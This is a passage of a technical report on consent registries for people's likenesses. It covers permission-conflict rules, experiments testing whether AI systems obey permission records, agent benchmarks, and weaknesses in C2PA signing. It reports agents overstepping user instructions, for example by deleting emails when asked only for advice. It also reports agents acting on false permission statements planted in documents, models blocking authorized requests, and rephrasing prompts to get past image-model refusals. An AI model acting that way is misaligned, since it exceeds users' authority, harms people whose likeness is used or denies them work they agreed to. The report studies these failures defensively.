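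The service should probably refuse for now, notify Ellery and the agency, and allow the ad if the agency produces a contract that is still valid. The cosmetics company would lose some days of advertising if the delay proved wrong, but nobody can fully recall an ad that should not have run. To stop people from using objections to hold up a campaign, the registry could set a deadline for evidence from everyone except the subject. Her ex-husband would have to show that the company's rules give him a veto.

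### Defaults inside the conflict rules

A designer who wants refusals to win still has to choose the right setting, because a rule for combining records may also decide what happens when there are none. OASIS defines these rules for XACML, among others:

| XACML rule | One permission and one refusal | No record applies |
|---|---|---|
| Deny-overrides | Refuse | No decision |
| Permit-overrides | Allow | No decision |
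| Deny-unless-permit | Allow | Refuse |
| Permit-unless-deny | Refuse | Allow |
| First-applicable | Follow whichever comes first in the list | No decision |

"Deny-unless-permit" refuses when nobody has registered, but it lets one permission outweigh any number of refusals, so the agency's entry would prevail over Ellery's. No rule in the table refuses in both situations. A designer who wants that has to combine deny-overrides with enforcement software that treats the lack of a decision as a refusal.

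Deny-overrides is also safer when the software can read only some of the records. If the agency's entry permits the ad and an error hides what may be a refusal from Ellery, deny-overrides returns "Indeterminate", while permit-overrides would allow the ad. OASIS's draft successor to XACML keeps the main combining rules and lets users define their own. A registry would need its own rule if it wanted to send conflicts for verification.

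ODRL's conflict setting has three values: permissions override prohibitions, prohibitions override permissions, or a contradiction voids the whole policy. W3C makes the last the default. If a registry merged Ellery's record with the agency's under that setting, a contradiction about advertising would also void her permission for audiobooks. Under default deny, this would only make the service too cautious. Under default allow, her refusal of advertising would also be void, and the service would make the ad.

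Ellery can't prevent this by giving prohibitions priority in her own record. If the agency gives permissions priority in its record, the merged policy has two incompatible settings, and W3C's rules void it again. A registry that uses ODRL should therefore evaluate each party's record separately and compare the results.

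## Experiments on whether models obey a permission record

After a service has found Ellery's record and settled any conflict over it, a model or a program still has to apply the record to the request. Ren tested five AI systems on this step with a real person's likeness, and found no other study that had done so in a literature search up to 29 November 2026. The systems almost always followed explicit records, but four of them sometimes concluded that an AI-generated portrait of a real person needed nobody's permission. Agents in other studies made many more mistakes, largely because they also had a task to finish.

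### Six permission states

The only subject was Ren, who signed a statement consenting to the study. The experiment consisted of 1,014 runs over three days in November 2026, using the public web versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Qwen and Kimi. Each run was a new conversation with a single message containing a picture of Ren, a request from a fictional company's marketing team, and a permission record in text form. The team wanted to use Ren's face in either a speaker portrait for a printed conference program or a paid online skincare ad.

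In the main task, the message also included the rule that the platform may use a real person's likeness only if that person's valid permission covers the stated purpose at the time of the request. The system had to answer "allow", "block" or "request verification". In a second task, the message left out the rule, and the system had to write an image-generation brief and a caption for the skincare ad.

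| Permission record | Right answer | Allowed, with the rule | Wrote the ad material, without the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granted for this purpose | Allow | 60 of 60 | 15 of 15 |
| None found | Request verification | 0 of 60 | 4 of 15 |
| Refused | Block | 0 of 60 | 0 of 15 |
| Granted for the other purpose only | Block | 0 of 60 | 3 of 15 |
| Granted, then withdrawn | Block | 0 of 60 | 0 of 15 |
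| None found, but the team reports verbal permission | Request verification | 0 of 60 | 5 of 15 |

With the rule, the systems allowed all 60 authorized requests in the core English tests and none of the 300 unauthorized ones. Ren also tried a more conversational prompt, a Chinese version for Qwen and Kimi, and an edited photograph. Including those tests, the systems wrongly allowed no requests in 540 runs.

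The 540 runs repeat just 48 combinations of prompt and image, so they are much weaker evidence than 540 separate requests would be. Even with 540 separate requests, a system that wrongly allowed one request in 200 would have about a 7% chance of making no errors. On a service that receives 100,000 unpermitted requests a day, that system would allow 500 of them.

The records were also easy to read. When a permission covered the request, the record and the request described the purpose in the same words. When it didn't, the record had a status such as "REFUSED" or named a different purpose. A short program that compared the two descriptions would have made no false allows either. None of the records had expired, and none had a debatable scope, such as if Ellery had agreed to "social media promotion" and the company wanted a paid endorsement. The experiment shows that these systems don't ignore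 a clear record, but anyone running a service also needs to know how the systems handle unclear ones.

The systems differed more in what they did when permission was missing. Where requesting verification was the right answer, ChatGPT chose it in 23 of 24 runs, Claude in 12, Gemini in 7, Qwen in 6 and Kimi in 5. They blocked the request in all the other runs. Ren scores a block in these cases as safe, but Ellery would lose work that she might have accepted. A service can avoid this problem by having ordinary code contact the subject whenever the registry returns "no record", whether the model requests verification or blocks the request.

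Without the rule, the systems wrote the ad material in 12 of 75 unauthorized runs. ChatGPT wrote it in nine of these, Gemini in two and Qwen in one. ChatGPT wrote it every time the record was missing, covered only the other purpose or came with a verbal claim, and each time it added a caveat about the license. Ren's advice to supply the rule with each request is sensible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the rule's effect, because the systems without the rule also had to deliver an ad, while those with it acted as reviewers and only had to give a verdict. Adding the rule to the writing task would have separated the two effects. The scoring was also less certain here, because an AI agent proposed the codes and one person checked them.

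### A portrait labeled as AI-generated

The second experiment added a provenance record to the prompt. This was a short text summary of the kind of information that C2PA attaches to files: how the file was made, whether it was AI-generated, and whether its signature was valid. The record listed a camera as the source of the original photograph and an AI image model as the source of the portrait that ChatGPT had generated from it. The rule and the skincare ad stayed the same.

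| Records in the prompt | Allowed, photograph | Allowed, AI-generated portrait |
|---|---|---|
| No permission, no provenance record | 0 of 15 | 0 of 14 |
| No permission, provenance record | 0 of 15 | 5 of 15 |
| No permission, provenance record naming the company as copyright holder | 0 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Refusal, provenance record | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Permission, provenance record | 15 of 15 | 13 of 15 |

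Across both images, the systems wrongly allowed the ad in 0 of 29 runs without a provenance record, 5 of 30 with one, and 8 of 30 when the record also named the company as the file's copyright holder. All 13 wrong approvals involved the AI-generated portrait, and each time the system's reasoning was that the rule didn't apply because an AI-generated image doesn't show a real person. ChatGPT allowed the ad in all three of its runs with the portrait and the copyright line, and Claude never did.

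Each answer included a separate line on whether the use was authorized. In nine of the 13 false allows that line read "NOT_AUTHORIZED", and in one more it read "UNKNOWN", so the systems were not mistaking the provenance record for a permission. Code that rejected any "ALLOW" without a matching "AUTHORIZED" would have stopped those ten.

Ren calls this reasoning a category error, though the mistake is partly understandable. The message didn't name the subject, and nobody can tell from the pixels alone whether an AI-generated face belongs to a private person or to no one. But every permission record referred to "the person shown in the attached image", which should have led a careful reviewer to request verification.

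The same ambiguity may explain why explicit refusals held in all 30 runs with a provenance record, since a refusal entered by the subject shows that the subject exists. If so, the error mainly endangers people who have never registered, because the model has no record showing that they exist. A service that had already matched the portrait to Ellery could name her in the prompt, or its rule could state that it covers AI-generated depictions of real people. Ren recommends wording the rule that way but didn't test it.

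The experiment also can't show which part of the provenance record caused the false allows, because it introduced the "AI-generated" label, the signature check and the account name together. The copyright version also changed the account to the company's own and produced only three more false allows, a difference that could easily be chance.

Claude was responsible for the two permitted requests that did not go through. In both runs it asked for the portrait to be verified, because the records didn't show whose likeness it was or whether the portrait predated the license. That caution is reasonable, but it delayed a use the subject had allowed.

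The systems wrote the ad material in 16 of 30 runs when they had a provenance record but no permission and were not given the rule. Ren compares this with 4 of 15 runs without a provenance record, but those 15 runs all used the photograph. With the photograph, adding a provenance record raised the count only from 4 to 6 of 15. The other ten cases used the portrait, which had no comparison runs without a provenance record. One system, Gemini, also wrote the material once despite a recorded refusal.

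### One face and no registry

Ren presents the study as a pilot that shows the failure exists but does not estimate how common it is. It used one face, one AI-generated portrait and three runs for each combination of system, image and condition. A famous face might produce different results, because a model that recognizes an actor has evidence that the picture shows a real person. Models can also misidentify faces. In two runs, Gemini named an unrelated public figure as the person in the AI-generated portrait, though it blocked both requests.

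The experiment put the records directly in the prompt, so it had no wrong matches, outdated copies or outages. A model that blocks after reading "no license record was found" may behave differently when a lookup times out and the prompt contains no record. The systems also produced only decisions and written briefs, so the experiment didn't test whether an image or video generator would have made the ad.

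The study discloses several connections to companies. Anthropic's coding agent operated the browser in tests that included Anthropic's Claude, which ran on a separate account. OpenAI's software made the portrait that OpenAI's ChatGPT judged. Ren is also involved in a commercial project with Volcengine, ByteDance's cloud business, on authorized AI use of artists' likenesses, and states that the project did not determine the results or the scoring. Companies that sell licensing have an interest in the finding that provenance alone is not enough. The main results leave little room for bias in scoring because each depends on a single word in the system's answer. The published prompts let others repeat the test, but the run-by-run data are available only on request.

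### Agents that have to act on a permission

An AI agent that uses tools can misuse a permission in more ways than a reviewer that only gives a verdict. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as office agents in a fictional consulting firm, with tools for reading files and sending messages. The benchmark has 135 pairs of scenarios. Both scenarios in a pair contain the same request, but one fact about authority differs, so the agent should carry out the request in one and refuse it in the other. For example, the user may have access to a client's files in only one of the two scenarios. In other pairs, the instruction comes from a document, and the scenarios differ either in whether a verified colleague wrote it or in whether the user's own permissions cover it.

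An agent passes a pair only if it gets both halves right, so always refusing scores zero.

| What the agent had to work with | Authorized requests completed | Unauthorized requests refused | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request alone | 61% | 40% | 5.8% |
| The request, the source of each document and the user's permissions | 63% | 86% | 49.3% |
| The same, with software blocking every unauthorized action | 63% | 100% | 62.9% |

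When the model sees only the request, it can't distinguish the two halves, so the 5.8% is due to chance. Information about authority made the agents refuse far more of the actions they should refuse, but it barely changed how often they carried out permitted ones. The blocking software can't raise that rate because it can only stop actions.

Siu and colleagues examined 500 failures on authorized requests. In 22%, the agent refused because the material was sensitive ("this is HR data"), and in 12% it claimed without evidence that some authorization was missing. The test itself caused some of the other failures. When the agent had full information, 15% of failures were runs that reached the five-turn limit, some after the agent tried to read a file that the test didn't support. Excluding the runs that reached the limit raises completion from 63% to about 67%, which is still low.

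The averages combine models that err in opposite directions. Grok 4.20 completed 79% of authorized requests but refused only 32% of unauthorized ones. GPT-5.4 and three other models refused at least 98% of unauthorized requests but completed only 33% to 61% of authorized ones. A video service using a model like GPT-5.4 would block nearly all misuse of Ellery's likeness, but it would also fail to make many of the ads she had agreed to.

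AuthGateBench, a 2026 workshop benchmark by Zhuang and colleagues, also uses pairs of cases that switch between block and allow. Ren cites it as evidence that models frequently block authorized actions. In the likeness experiment, by contrast, the systems wrongly held up only 2 of 174 permitted requests.

Siu and colleagues also planted false statements of authority in documents that the agents read. The agents acted on these statements in 25 of 300 runs. Six of the ten models never did, but DeepSeek V3.2 acted on 9 of 15 false grants of permission. A generation service that puts a user's uploaded brief and the registry's reply into the same prompt runs a similar risk, because the brief can contain text that imitates a permission record.

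### Permissions implied by an instruction

People rarely write their agent a list of permitted actions. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies agents whose limits follow only from what the user asked for. In the opening example, a user asks only for advice on which emails to archive or delete. The agent gives its suggestions but also archives and deletes some emails, which goes beyond the request even though no important email is lost.

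The benchmark AuthorizationBench has 286 tasks based on 44 documented cases of agents overstepping. Each task lists in advance the actions that would exceed the user's instruction, and the test environment does not block them. Four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three agent programs, produced 6,864 runs. The agents overstepped in 19.2% of them, and the rate for individual setups ranged from 10.5% to 26.6%. A language model scored the runs, and a human checker agreed with 97 of 100 of its judgments on overstepping. The true rate could be higher, because the benchmark counts only actions listed beforehand.

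More reasoning made no overall difference to how often the agents overstepped, with a rate of 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, they overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5% of runs) than under malicious instructions (17.6%). A service that tests its permission check only against hostile prompts would therefore miss much of the problem, since ordinary pressure, such as a marketing team's deadline for a half-finished campaign, may be enough to make an agent overstep.

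Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. Zhang and colleagues found a difference in the same direction for every model and agent program, but the agents chose when to ask, so the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways. The simulated user also always answered and always rejected proposals that went too far, whereas Ellery's agent may take three days to reply.

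*DelegationBench* (2026) reports that models ask for permission less often when they are acting than they say someone should. The verification requests in the likeness experiment were statements about what should be done, so ChatGPT's 23 out of 24 may overstate how often it would stop to ask while making an ad.

### Why the agents did worse

The age of the models explains only part of the gap. Siu and colleagues ran their tests in April and May 2026 on models that now have successors. But Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which is from the same generation as GPT-5.6 Terra, the model used in Ren's ChatGPT runs. Sol overstepped in 13.5% to 18.9% of runs, depending on the agent program.

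How explicit a permission is matters a great deal to whether a model obeys it. The likeness experiment gave the model one record, with a status and a purpose, and a rule for applying it. An agent sorting an inbox has to infer from "suggest which messages to delete" that it may not delete any. In SudoBench, the agent received a list of permissions but had to work out which ones a request needed.

Jing and colleagues gave eight guardrail setups 160 requests with explicit evidence of permission, such as a grant that was either active or revoked. Two setups, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS Safeguard, got all 160 right. Yet the same Safeguard model wrongly denied many lawful requests under the formal access policies. In one case, it failed to recognize that a user could view an expense report because submitting it made her an editor and editors could view it. A likeness license can have the same structure.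 For example, Ellery may permit her studio to promote a film, and the studio may permit a distributor to make the trailers.

The other six setups made mistakes even on the explicit requests. Nemotron, for example, allowed 58 of the 80 forbidden requests. The five consumer systems' perfect score on clear records is therefore an achievement, but it doesn't predict how they would handle a chain of licenses.

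Agents probably make more errors when they have a task to finish, because this gives them a reason to keep going that a reviewer lacks. The 12 unauthorized briefs in the likeness experiment came from the task in which the systems had something to write. A service would be safer if it gave the decision to a separate reviewer that sees the record, the rule and the extracted request, and has no part in making the ad. The agent that makes the ad could start only after the reviewer approves.

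### True records attached to the wrong face

Each of Ren's prompts made clear whose record it contained, but a registry search may return several records with photographs, and a model would have to choose among them. *Whose record is this?* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines a similar problem in models that use stored notes to answer questions about a user's pictures. Its claims do not concern consent, so its results apply here only by analogy.

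Suppose the store holds a true note that Alice visited Kyoto, but someone has attached it to Bob. A model that answers "Kyoto" when asked about a picture of Bob has used a true note for the wrong person. Mao and colleagues built 3,690 test cases with 87 identities, keeping the question, pictures and notes fixed and changing only which picture a note belonged to. Five openly available models used the wrong person's note in 20% to 64% of the cases with a single wrong attachment. When the researchers removed the notes, none of the wrong answers they rechecked came back, so the models had relied on the notes rather than guessing.

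Before releasing a note, the paper's remedy checks that the person in the picture is in the store, that the note belongs to that person, and that the note answers the question. In a likeness registry, the equivalent checks would be that Ellery has enrolled, that the record is hers, and that it covers face cream ads. Checking each note's attachment before the model saw it cut a Qwen model's exposure to wrong notes from 43.6% to 3.1%, but it also cut the share of correct notes that got through from 86.3% to 60.9%. In a permission check, the first change would mean fewer false allows and the second more false blocks.

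Of the three checks, the hardest to make from appearance is whether the person is in the store at all. Suppose software compares a photograph of an enrolled person with three people in the store and gets similarity scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5. A photograph of someone who isn't enrolled gets 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The ranking and the gaps between the scores are identical, so a system that uses only those must treat both photographs the same way. Mao and colleagues prove more generally that if such a system releases a note for absent people at most 2% of the time, it can release one for the matching enrolled people at most 2% of the time.

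A registry therefore needs either an absolute threshold tested on people who haven't enrolled or proof of identity that doesn't depend on appearance. In a separate test with 560 cases, trusted identity tokens reduced wrong releases to zero. But the researchers supplied those tokens, and a user who uploads a stranger's photograph won't supply one.

### Safeguards in image models

None of these experiments had a model generate a picture of a person. *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (Hoag, Modas and colleagues, March 2026) did, testing 14 image models with 1,809 prompts about 201 celebrities, fictional characters and company logos. Some prompts named the target and others only described it. The researchers recorded whether each model refused, and a vision model judged whether the target was recognizable in any resulting picture.

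All 11 commercial models refused some prompts, from about 1% for Stability AI's models to about 50% for Amazon's Titan Image G2. The three open models, which the researchers ran themselves, refused none. Each of the 14 models produced recognizable characters, people or logos in more than 10% of attempts.

The benchmark measures how well existing safeguards recognize a protected person or character. It doesn't vary permission, so a refusal to draw the actor Daniel Craig counts the same whether or not he would have agreed, and the results don't measure whether a service could let a licensed request through. The strictest models seem to work largely like blocklists. Two Amazon models and Runway's Gen-4 Image refused about 80% of prompts that named their target, and nearly all of them when logos are excluded. Their refusal rates were two to five times lower when the prompt described the target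 without naming it.

Across all the models, prompts without a name led to refusals only 7% to 8% of the time and to recognizable results 27% to 28% of the time. Celebrities had the lowest rate of recognizable pictures of any category. The prompts may explain this more than safeguards do, because another model wrote them and they were often vague. One described Craig as tall and lean, with short dark hair and blue eyes, a description that fits many men. The vision model used to judge the pictures was also only 68% accurate on a separate set of labeled images, so small differences between models mean little.

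The researchers read refusals directly from each service's error codes, so the refusal rates don't depend on that judge. They still varied with the form of the description. Google's Nano Banana refused 39% of short descriptions of celebrities written in ordinary sentences, but only 4% of keyword lists describing the same people, so a user whose sentence is refused can try again with a keyword list.

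## Forged permissions and the record of C2PA

A model that applies every record correctly will still approve the face cream ad if somebody has forged Ellery's permission. Likeness registries are too new to have a history of forgeries. The closest real-world evidence comes from C2PA, a standard that camera and software makers already use to sign files and under which people have obtained false signatures.

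### Where a false permission can enter

The easiest way to forge a permission is probably to enroll as Ellery. An impostor opens an account in her name, links to a plausible website and chooses "allowed", and the registry then presents the false record as genuine. To prevent this, the registry should check identity before accepting a permission, for example by comparing a live recording of the applicant with an identity document. Live checks can fail, as Sora's did within a day, so the registry should also hold a new permission for a few days and ask Ellery about it, using contact details it found independently. If it stores face templates, it can also search for an existing entry with the same face. It can require less proof for a refusal, because under default deny a false refusal changes nothing until the real Ellery tries to grant permission.

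Someone claiming to be Ellery's agent may not represent her, or a real agent may permit more than she agreed to. She should therefore file a delegation that names the agent, the uses the agent may permit and an end date. The registry's software can then reject any permission outside those limits and notify her of the ones it accepts. After the end date, it can reject permissions from a former agency even if the agency's password still works.

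Someone may also alter the registry's answer on its way to the service, changing "prohibited" to "allowed". An encrypted connection keeps outsiders from doing this, but a service may get its answers through a reseller, where the encryption ends and the answer could be changed. If the registry digitally signs each answer, the service can check the signature to detect changes, however many companies pass the answer on.

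A user needs no technical skill to paste an invented record into the prompt. To defend against this, the service should fetch every record itself and treat anything in the user's text or files as an unverified claim. Telling the model to be careful isn't enough, since some agents in SudoBench acted on planted statements of authority.

Finally, an intruder or a dishonest employee may add a false permission to the registry, which then signs it like any other. The registry can require two employees to approve any change staff make, and keep its signing key in hardware that never releases it. Ellery could also sign her own record with a key on her phone. A compromised registry could then hide her permission or serve an old version, but it couldn't forge one. The weak point is replacing a lost phone, because an impostor can also ask the registry to accept a new key.

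### What a signed answer contains

To sign an answer, the registry's software combines it with a secret key to produce a short code called a signature. Only the holder of the secret key can produce the signature, but anyone can check it with the matching public key. The check fails if even one character of the answer has changed. The service has to get the public key in advance, because a forger who can replace the answer could also send a public key that matches the forged signature.

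Besides the decision itself, the answer about the face cream ad needs these fields:

| Field | Content in this case | Fraud it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The actor Marta Ellery's registry ID | Using the pottery teacher's permission for the actor |
| Purpose | Paid cosmetics advertising on Instagram | Using permission for a conference portrait to make an ad |
| Requester | The video service and the cosmetics company's account | Copying an answer that another company received |
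| One-time number | A random number the service sent with its query | Replaying an "allowed" from before Ellery withdrew permission |
| Expiry | Five minutes after signing | Keeping a genuine answer until it is out of date |
| Signature | A code computed from all the other fields | Inventing an answer, or combining parts of two real ones |

The service has to compare each field in the registry's answer with its request, because an answer can have a valid signature and still be about someone else. Caching weakens the protection against outdated answers. The one-time number proves that an answer was fresh when it arrived, but after that only the expiry time limits how long the service can reuse it.

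One-time numbers also require the registry to sign each answer when it sends it, so it must keep a signing key on an internet-connected server. The registry can limit the damage from a theft by replacing that key every day and keeping the key used to certify it offline.

A "no record" reply needs a signature too. If the model allows depictions by default, anyone who could replace Ellery's refusal with an unsigned "no record" would get the ad made.

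If a marketing team lies about its purpose, no field will reveal the lie. The signature shows that the registry gave this answer, but not that Ellery wrote the record behind it.

### Checking the signature in code

Checking a signature takes exact arithmetic on very large numbers. An ordinary program does this in a fraction of a second, but a language model reading the same text can't reliably distinguish a real signature from random characters. It may accept a written statement that the check succeeded, even though a forger can type the same statement. The provenance records in Ren's experiment contained such a statement, and none of the models could verify it.

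A model with programming tools could run the check, but it might skip it, or misreport the result after reading a persuasive message from the user. The service's own code should therefore verify the answer before anything reaches the model, and stop the request if the check fails. If the check succeeds, the code passes the verified fields to the model, but it should still block generation when the decision is "prohibited", whatever the model concludes.

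### A public log of permissions

Signatures don't help if a dishonest operator or an intruder controls the registry. Web browsers had the same problem with certification authorities, the organizations that vouch for websites, because any of them could issue a certificate for any site. In 2011 intruders at the Dutch authority DigiNotar issued false certificates for Google and other sites. Google engineers then designed Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that accept certificates from anyone and make any removal detectable.

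Such a log hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single root hash is left. The operator signs the root. In a log of a million entries, about twenty hashes are enough to prove that a particular entry is included. A similar short proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's, unchanged.

If services accept a permission only with proof that it is in the log, an intruder who wants to use a false permission for Ellery has to publish it there. Her agency, which watches the log for her ID, will then see an entry she never approved. But if the agency looks only once a day, the intruder has up to a day to make ads. The registry could prevent this by making permissions take effect a day after they enter the log, while refusals apply at once.

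The log can also expose a registry that tells the video service "allowed" and Ellery's agency "prohibited". To give both answers, the registry has to maintain two versions of the log, which have different roots. Once the service and the agency compare roots for logs of the same length, the registry's signatures on them prove that it lied to one of them. Somebody has to make the comparison, so a registry could be required to have each root countersigned by independent organizations that compare the roots they receive.

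Proof that Ellery's permission is in the log doesn't show that it is still in force, since she may have withdrawn it in a later entry. The registry would also need a signed index with exactly one current record for each ID. It could publish hashes of the records with a random value mixed in, and reveal the contents only to Ellery and to services that query her record. Otherwise anyone reading the log could see which work she accepts.

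The method is weakest against enrollment fraud. A website's address is unique, so its owner knows what to look for, but an impostor who enrolls a second "Marta Ellery" receives a new ID. An agency that watches only the old ID will miss the fraud, and someone who has never enrolled has no ID to watch.

### How C2PA signs a file's history

C2PA stands for Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, the industry group that writes the standard. The standard's signed record, called a manifest, contains assertions (statements about the file), a claim that ties them together, and a signature, according to the group's guide to common questions (C2PA, 2025). One required assertion lists actions such as "created" or "edited". Another holds a hash that binds the manifest to the file's contents.

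A certificate links the signing key to its holder, usually the company that made the camera or software. C2PA publishes a trust list of the authorities whose certificates should be accepted by software that checks manifests. Its specification defines three levels for a manifest. A manifest is "well-formed" if it follows the format. It is "valid" if, in addition, nobody has changed it since signing, the certificate was in date, and no check has found the certificate revoked. It is "trusted" if the certificate also comes from an accepted authority.

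Even a trusted manifest can contain false statements. According to C2PA's guide, the system doesn't determine whether provenance data is true. A company with a valid certificate can state in a signed manifest that a photograph shows Ellery in Paris, but the signature proves only who made the statement.

### Five security goals

In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) tested the standard against five goals. C2PA claims two: that software can detect tampering with a manifest's claims and with the parts of the file that the hash covers. The researchers added three that they consider essential. The signing and checking software should agree on the time of signing, different checkers should reach the same verdict, and a change anywhere in the file should be detectable. They concluded that C2PA meets none of the five.

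Much of that verdict rests on revocation. Conforming software doesn't have to check whether a signer's certificate has been revoked, so a thief with a stolen key can go on signing, which defeats all five goals at once. The other failures are narrower:

- Nothing in the signed data refers to the time stamp, so the researchers could replace one without detection, and checkers displayed the new date.
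- Google's Pixel 10 Pro left a photograph's location outside the protected part of the file. The researchers changed the location, and a conforming checker displayed the false one.
- An image from a pilot by Arizona's Secretary of State passed in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file hadn't changed.

The location test is hard to reconcile with C2PA's guide, which says that any change to a file will invalidate its manifest. But leaving the location unprotected lets a photographer remove it later for privacy, and the specification, unlike the guide, claims to protect only the rest of the file. The problems with checkers and certification are harder to excuse. Golaszewski and colleagues report that the conformance program certified products without technical review, and that conforming checkers gave contradictory results for the same image.

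C2PA doesn't appear to have replied to the study. Its guide, which predates the study, describes a program that holds products to security requirements and permits third-party testing. It also recommends storing proof of the certificate's status in the manifest when signing. The Content Authenticity Initiative, which develops open-source C2PA tools, argues that a time stamp can show that a signature was made while its certificate was valid, so verifiers needn't check for revocation later. Version 2.3 of the specification, from January 2026, includes some of the researchers' suggestions, as does the Pixel 10 Pro. Version 2.4, from April, addressed none of their concerns.

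### Nikon's revoked certificates

The time-stamp argument works when a thief starts signing with a stolen key after its owner has revoked the certificate, but not when a device signs something false while its certificate is still valid, as Nikon found in 2025.

Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6III camera on 27 August and confirmed a fault eight days later. The photographer Adam Horshack had found that he could use the camera's multiple-exposure mode to sign a picture taken on a camera with no certificate. He later got the Z6III to sign an AI-generated image of a pug flying a plane. Nikon suspended the service and told users in September that it would invalidate every certificate issued since the launch, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025).

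The certificate was genuine, and the camera signed the data it was given. Nobody had stolen a key or broken the cryptography. A permission registry fails in the same way if it signs an impostor's record.

The suspension stopped Nikon from issuing new certificates, but a camera lost its existing one only when it connected to Nikon's cloud service. An owner could keep signing images by keeping the camera offline. Nikon warns in its manual that an offline camera will still display a revoked certificate as valid.

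Revocation also depended on software that Nikon didn't control. PetaPixel reported that the available checking tools didn't check for revoked certificates by default, though Horshack's images failed when he forced the check. Golaszewski and colleagues date the revocation to November. More than six months later, they found that Adobe's checker still showed the signature on an AI image as valid. A second conforming checker, Verifieddit, showed it as invalid, and neither indicated that there had been a revocation.

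The service was still disabled in August 2026, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026). Nikon updated the camera's firmware in October, but the changes listed in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Z6III firmware update version 2.01 released* (2026) do not include a C2PA fix.

Horshack's camera signed the fake image of a pug before Nikon revoked anything, so an accurate time stamp would make the fake look more credible. Nikon had to void signatures made before it knew of the fault, and a likeness registry needs to be able to do the same with permissions. If Ellery withdraws a real permission in April, a clip made under it in March remains legitimate. But if the registry's operators learn in April that an impostor wrote the permission, the March clip was never legitimate, and they should mark the record "void from the start" so that services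 know to find and remove the clip.

Camera makers can also check images before signing them. According to Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution*, the company's technology can verify that a camera captured a three-dimensional subject and not a picture on a screen. This check might not have caught the pug image, because Horshack fed it to the camera as data. Similarly, a registry that requires a live recording has to verify that the recording comes from a real camera, because an impostor could send an AI-generated video instead.

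### Valid manifests on watermarked AI images

Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026), in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, produced files whose manifest and watermark indicated conflicting origins. They generated 500 images with Stable Diffusion XL and hid a watermark in each image's pixels that marked it as AI-generated. They then signed every image twice, once with a manifest that disclosed the AI model and once with a manifest that described an edit in a photo program and left out the field for the image's source.

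Every manifest passed the signature check, and every watermark remained readable. The Content Credentials Verify website showed the misleading version of one example as a human edit, with no mention of AI. The site warned that it didn't recognize the certificate's issuer, because the researchers had made their own certificate. They argue that a commercial certificate would remove the warning, and that someone could get the same result by lightly editing an AI image in Photoshop, but they tested neither.

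They describe the two manifests as differing only by one omitted field, which C2PA permits, but the misleading manifest also named a different program and replaced "created" with "edited". C2PA's implementation guidance calls for a source type on newly created content, so declaring an edit helped avoid the disclosure. The Content Authenticity Initiative has since changed its signing tool to add the source file to the new manifest by default. This preserves an honest history where one exists, but these images had no earlier manifest.

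As a remedy, Nemecek and colleagues check both the manifest and the watermark, and flag any image that has a watermark but whose valid manifest doesn't disclose AI use. The method classified all 3,500 test images correctly, including some they had compressed, cropped or degraded to resemble screenshots. The perfect score is largely due to the test setup, which used one robust watermark that nobody tried to remove.

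A permission check can compare the person covered by a signed permission with the face in the uploaded photograph, because neither the signature check nor the face match alone would reveal a mismatch.

### Lost metadata and named people

Manifests are as easy to lose as other metadata. C2PA acknowledges in its guide that social media platforms routinely remove or corrupt them, and in its security notes that the standard offers no protection against complete removal. A watermark or fingerprint can be used to find a copy of the manifest in an online repository, but fingerprint matches are approximate, so C2PA recommends that a person review them. Kaye and Dixon (2025) warn in *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* that people may doubt genuine content because its metadata is missing.

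A C2PA signature normally identifies the company that made the tool. The Creator Assertions Working Group's specification *Identity Assertion* (2024) also lets named people and organizations prove control of a digital identity and sign a statement of their role in the file's history. How much this proves depends on how carefully somebody checked the identity, and C2PA leaves that check to outside specifications.

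A photographer could use an identity assertion to prove that she took a portrait of Ellery. A registry could use the same kind of credential to check that a permission comes from the agent Ellery named.

### What carries over to a permission registry

The Nikon case applies most directly to permission registries, because a registry can also put a genuine signature on a false record. The disagreement between checkers is relevant too. Self-certification evidently wasn't enough for C2PA, so a service that claims to honor a registry should have to pass an outsider's tests with forged signatures, expired answers and someone else's one-time number.

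Registries will also need a trust list, especially if several compete, but C2PA's list is too broad for this purpose. It identifies authorities that may certify signers, but a service needs to know whose permissions each signer may give. An agency's key should therefore work only for clients who have named that agency. Services should also check whether a listed certificate has been revoked. The press standards body IPTC keeps a list of certificates for verified news publishers and warns that a revoked certificate may still be on it.

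C2PA's trust rules would be dangerous if copied exactly. The specification allows viewers to add signers they trust, which is sensible for someone who wants to know where a photograph came from. But the cosmetics company wants the permission check to return "allowed", so it would add itself as a trusted signer if it could.

Other weaknesses of C2PA matter much less here. Uploading a photograph can strip its manifest but doesn't affect Ellery's refusal, which is stored in the registry. A permission answer is short enough to sign in full, leaving no unprotected section for locations. It also doesn't have to remain verifiable for years, as a news photograph does, except as evidence in a later dispute. But unlike a manifest, which is stored in the file, a fresh permission answer requires the registry to be online.

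## When the registry does not answer

Suppose the cosmetics company asks for its face cream ad, and the service queries the registry about Marta Ellery but has no reply after ten seconds. The service has to decide what to do without knowing what her record contains. Hutiri and colleagues give a rule for when the registry returns an empty reply, but not for when no reply arrives. Ren's experiment includes six permission states, but none is an unanswered lookup. The evidence on unanswered lookups therefore comes from calculation and from older systems, mainly web browsers.

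### The break-even point

Let *p* be the chance that a request lacks permission, *H* the harm of an unauthorized generation, and *B* the loss from refusing a permitted one. If the service proceeds without an answer, it causes an expected loss of *pH*. If it refuses, the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*B*. Refusing is better when *pH* is larger than (1 − *p*)*B*, which simplifies to

*p* > *B* / (*B* + *H*).

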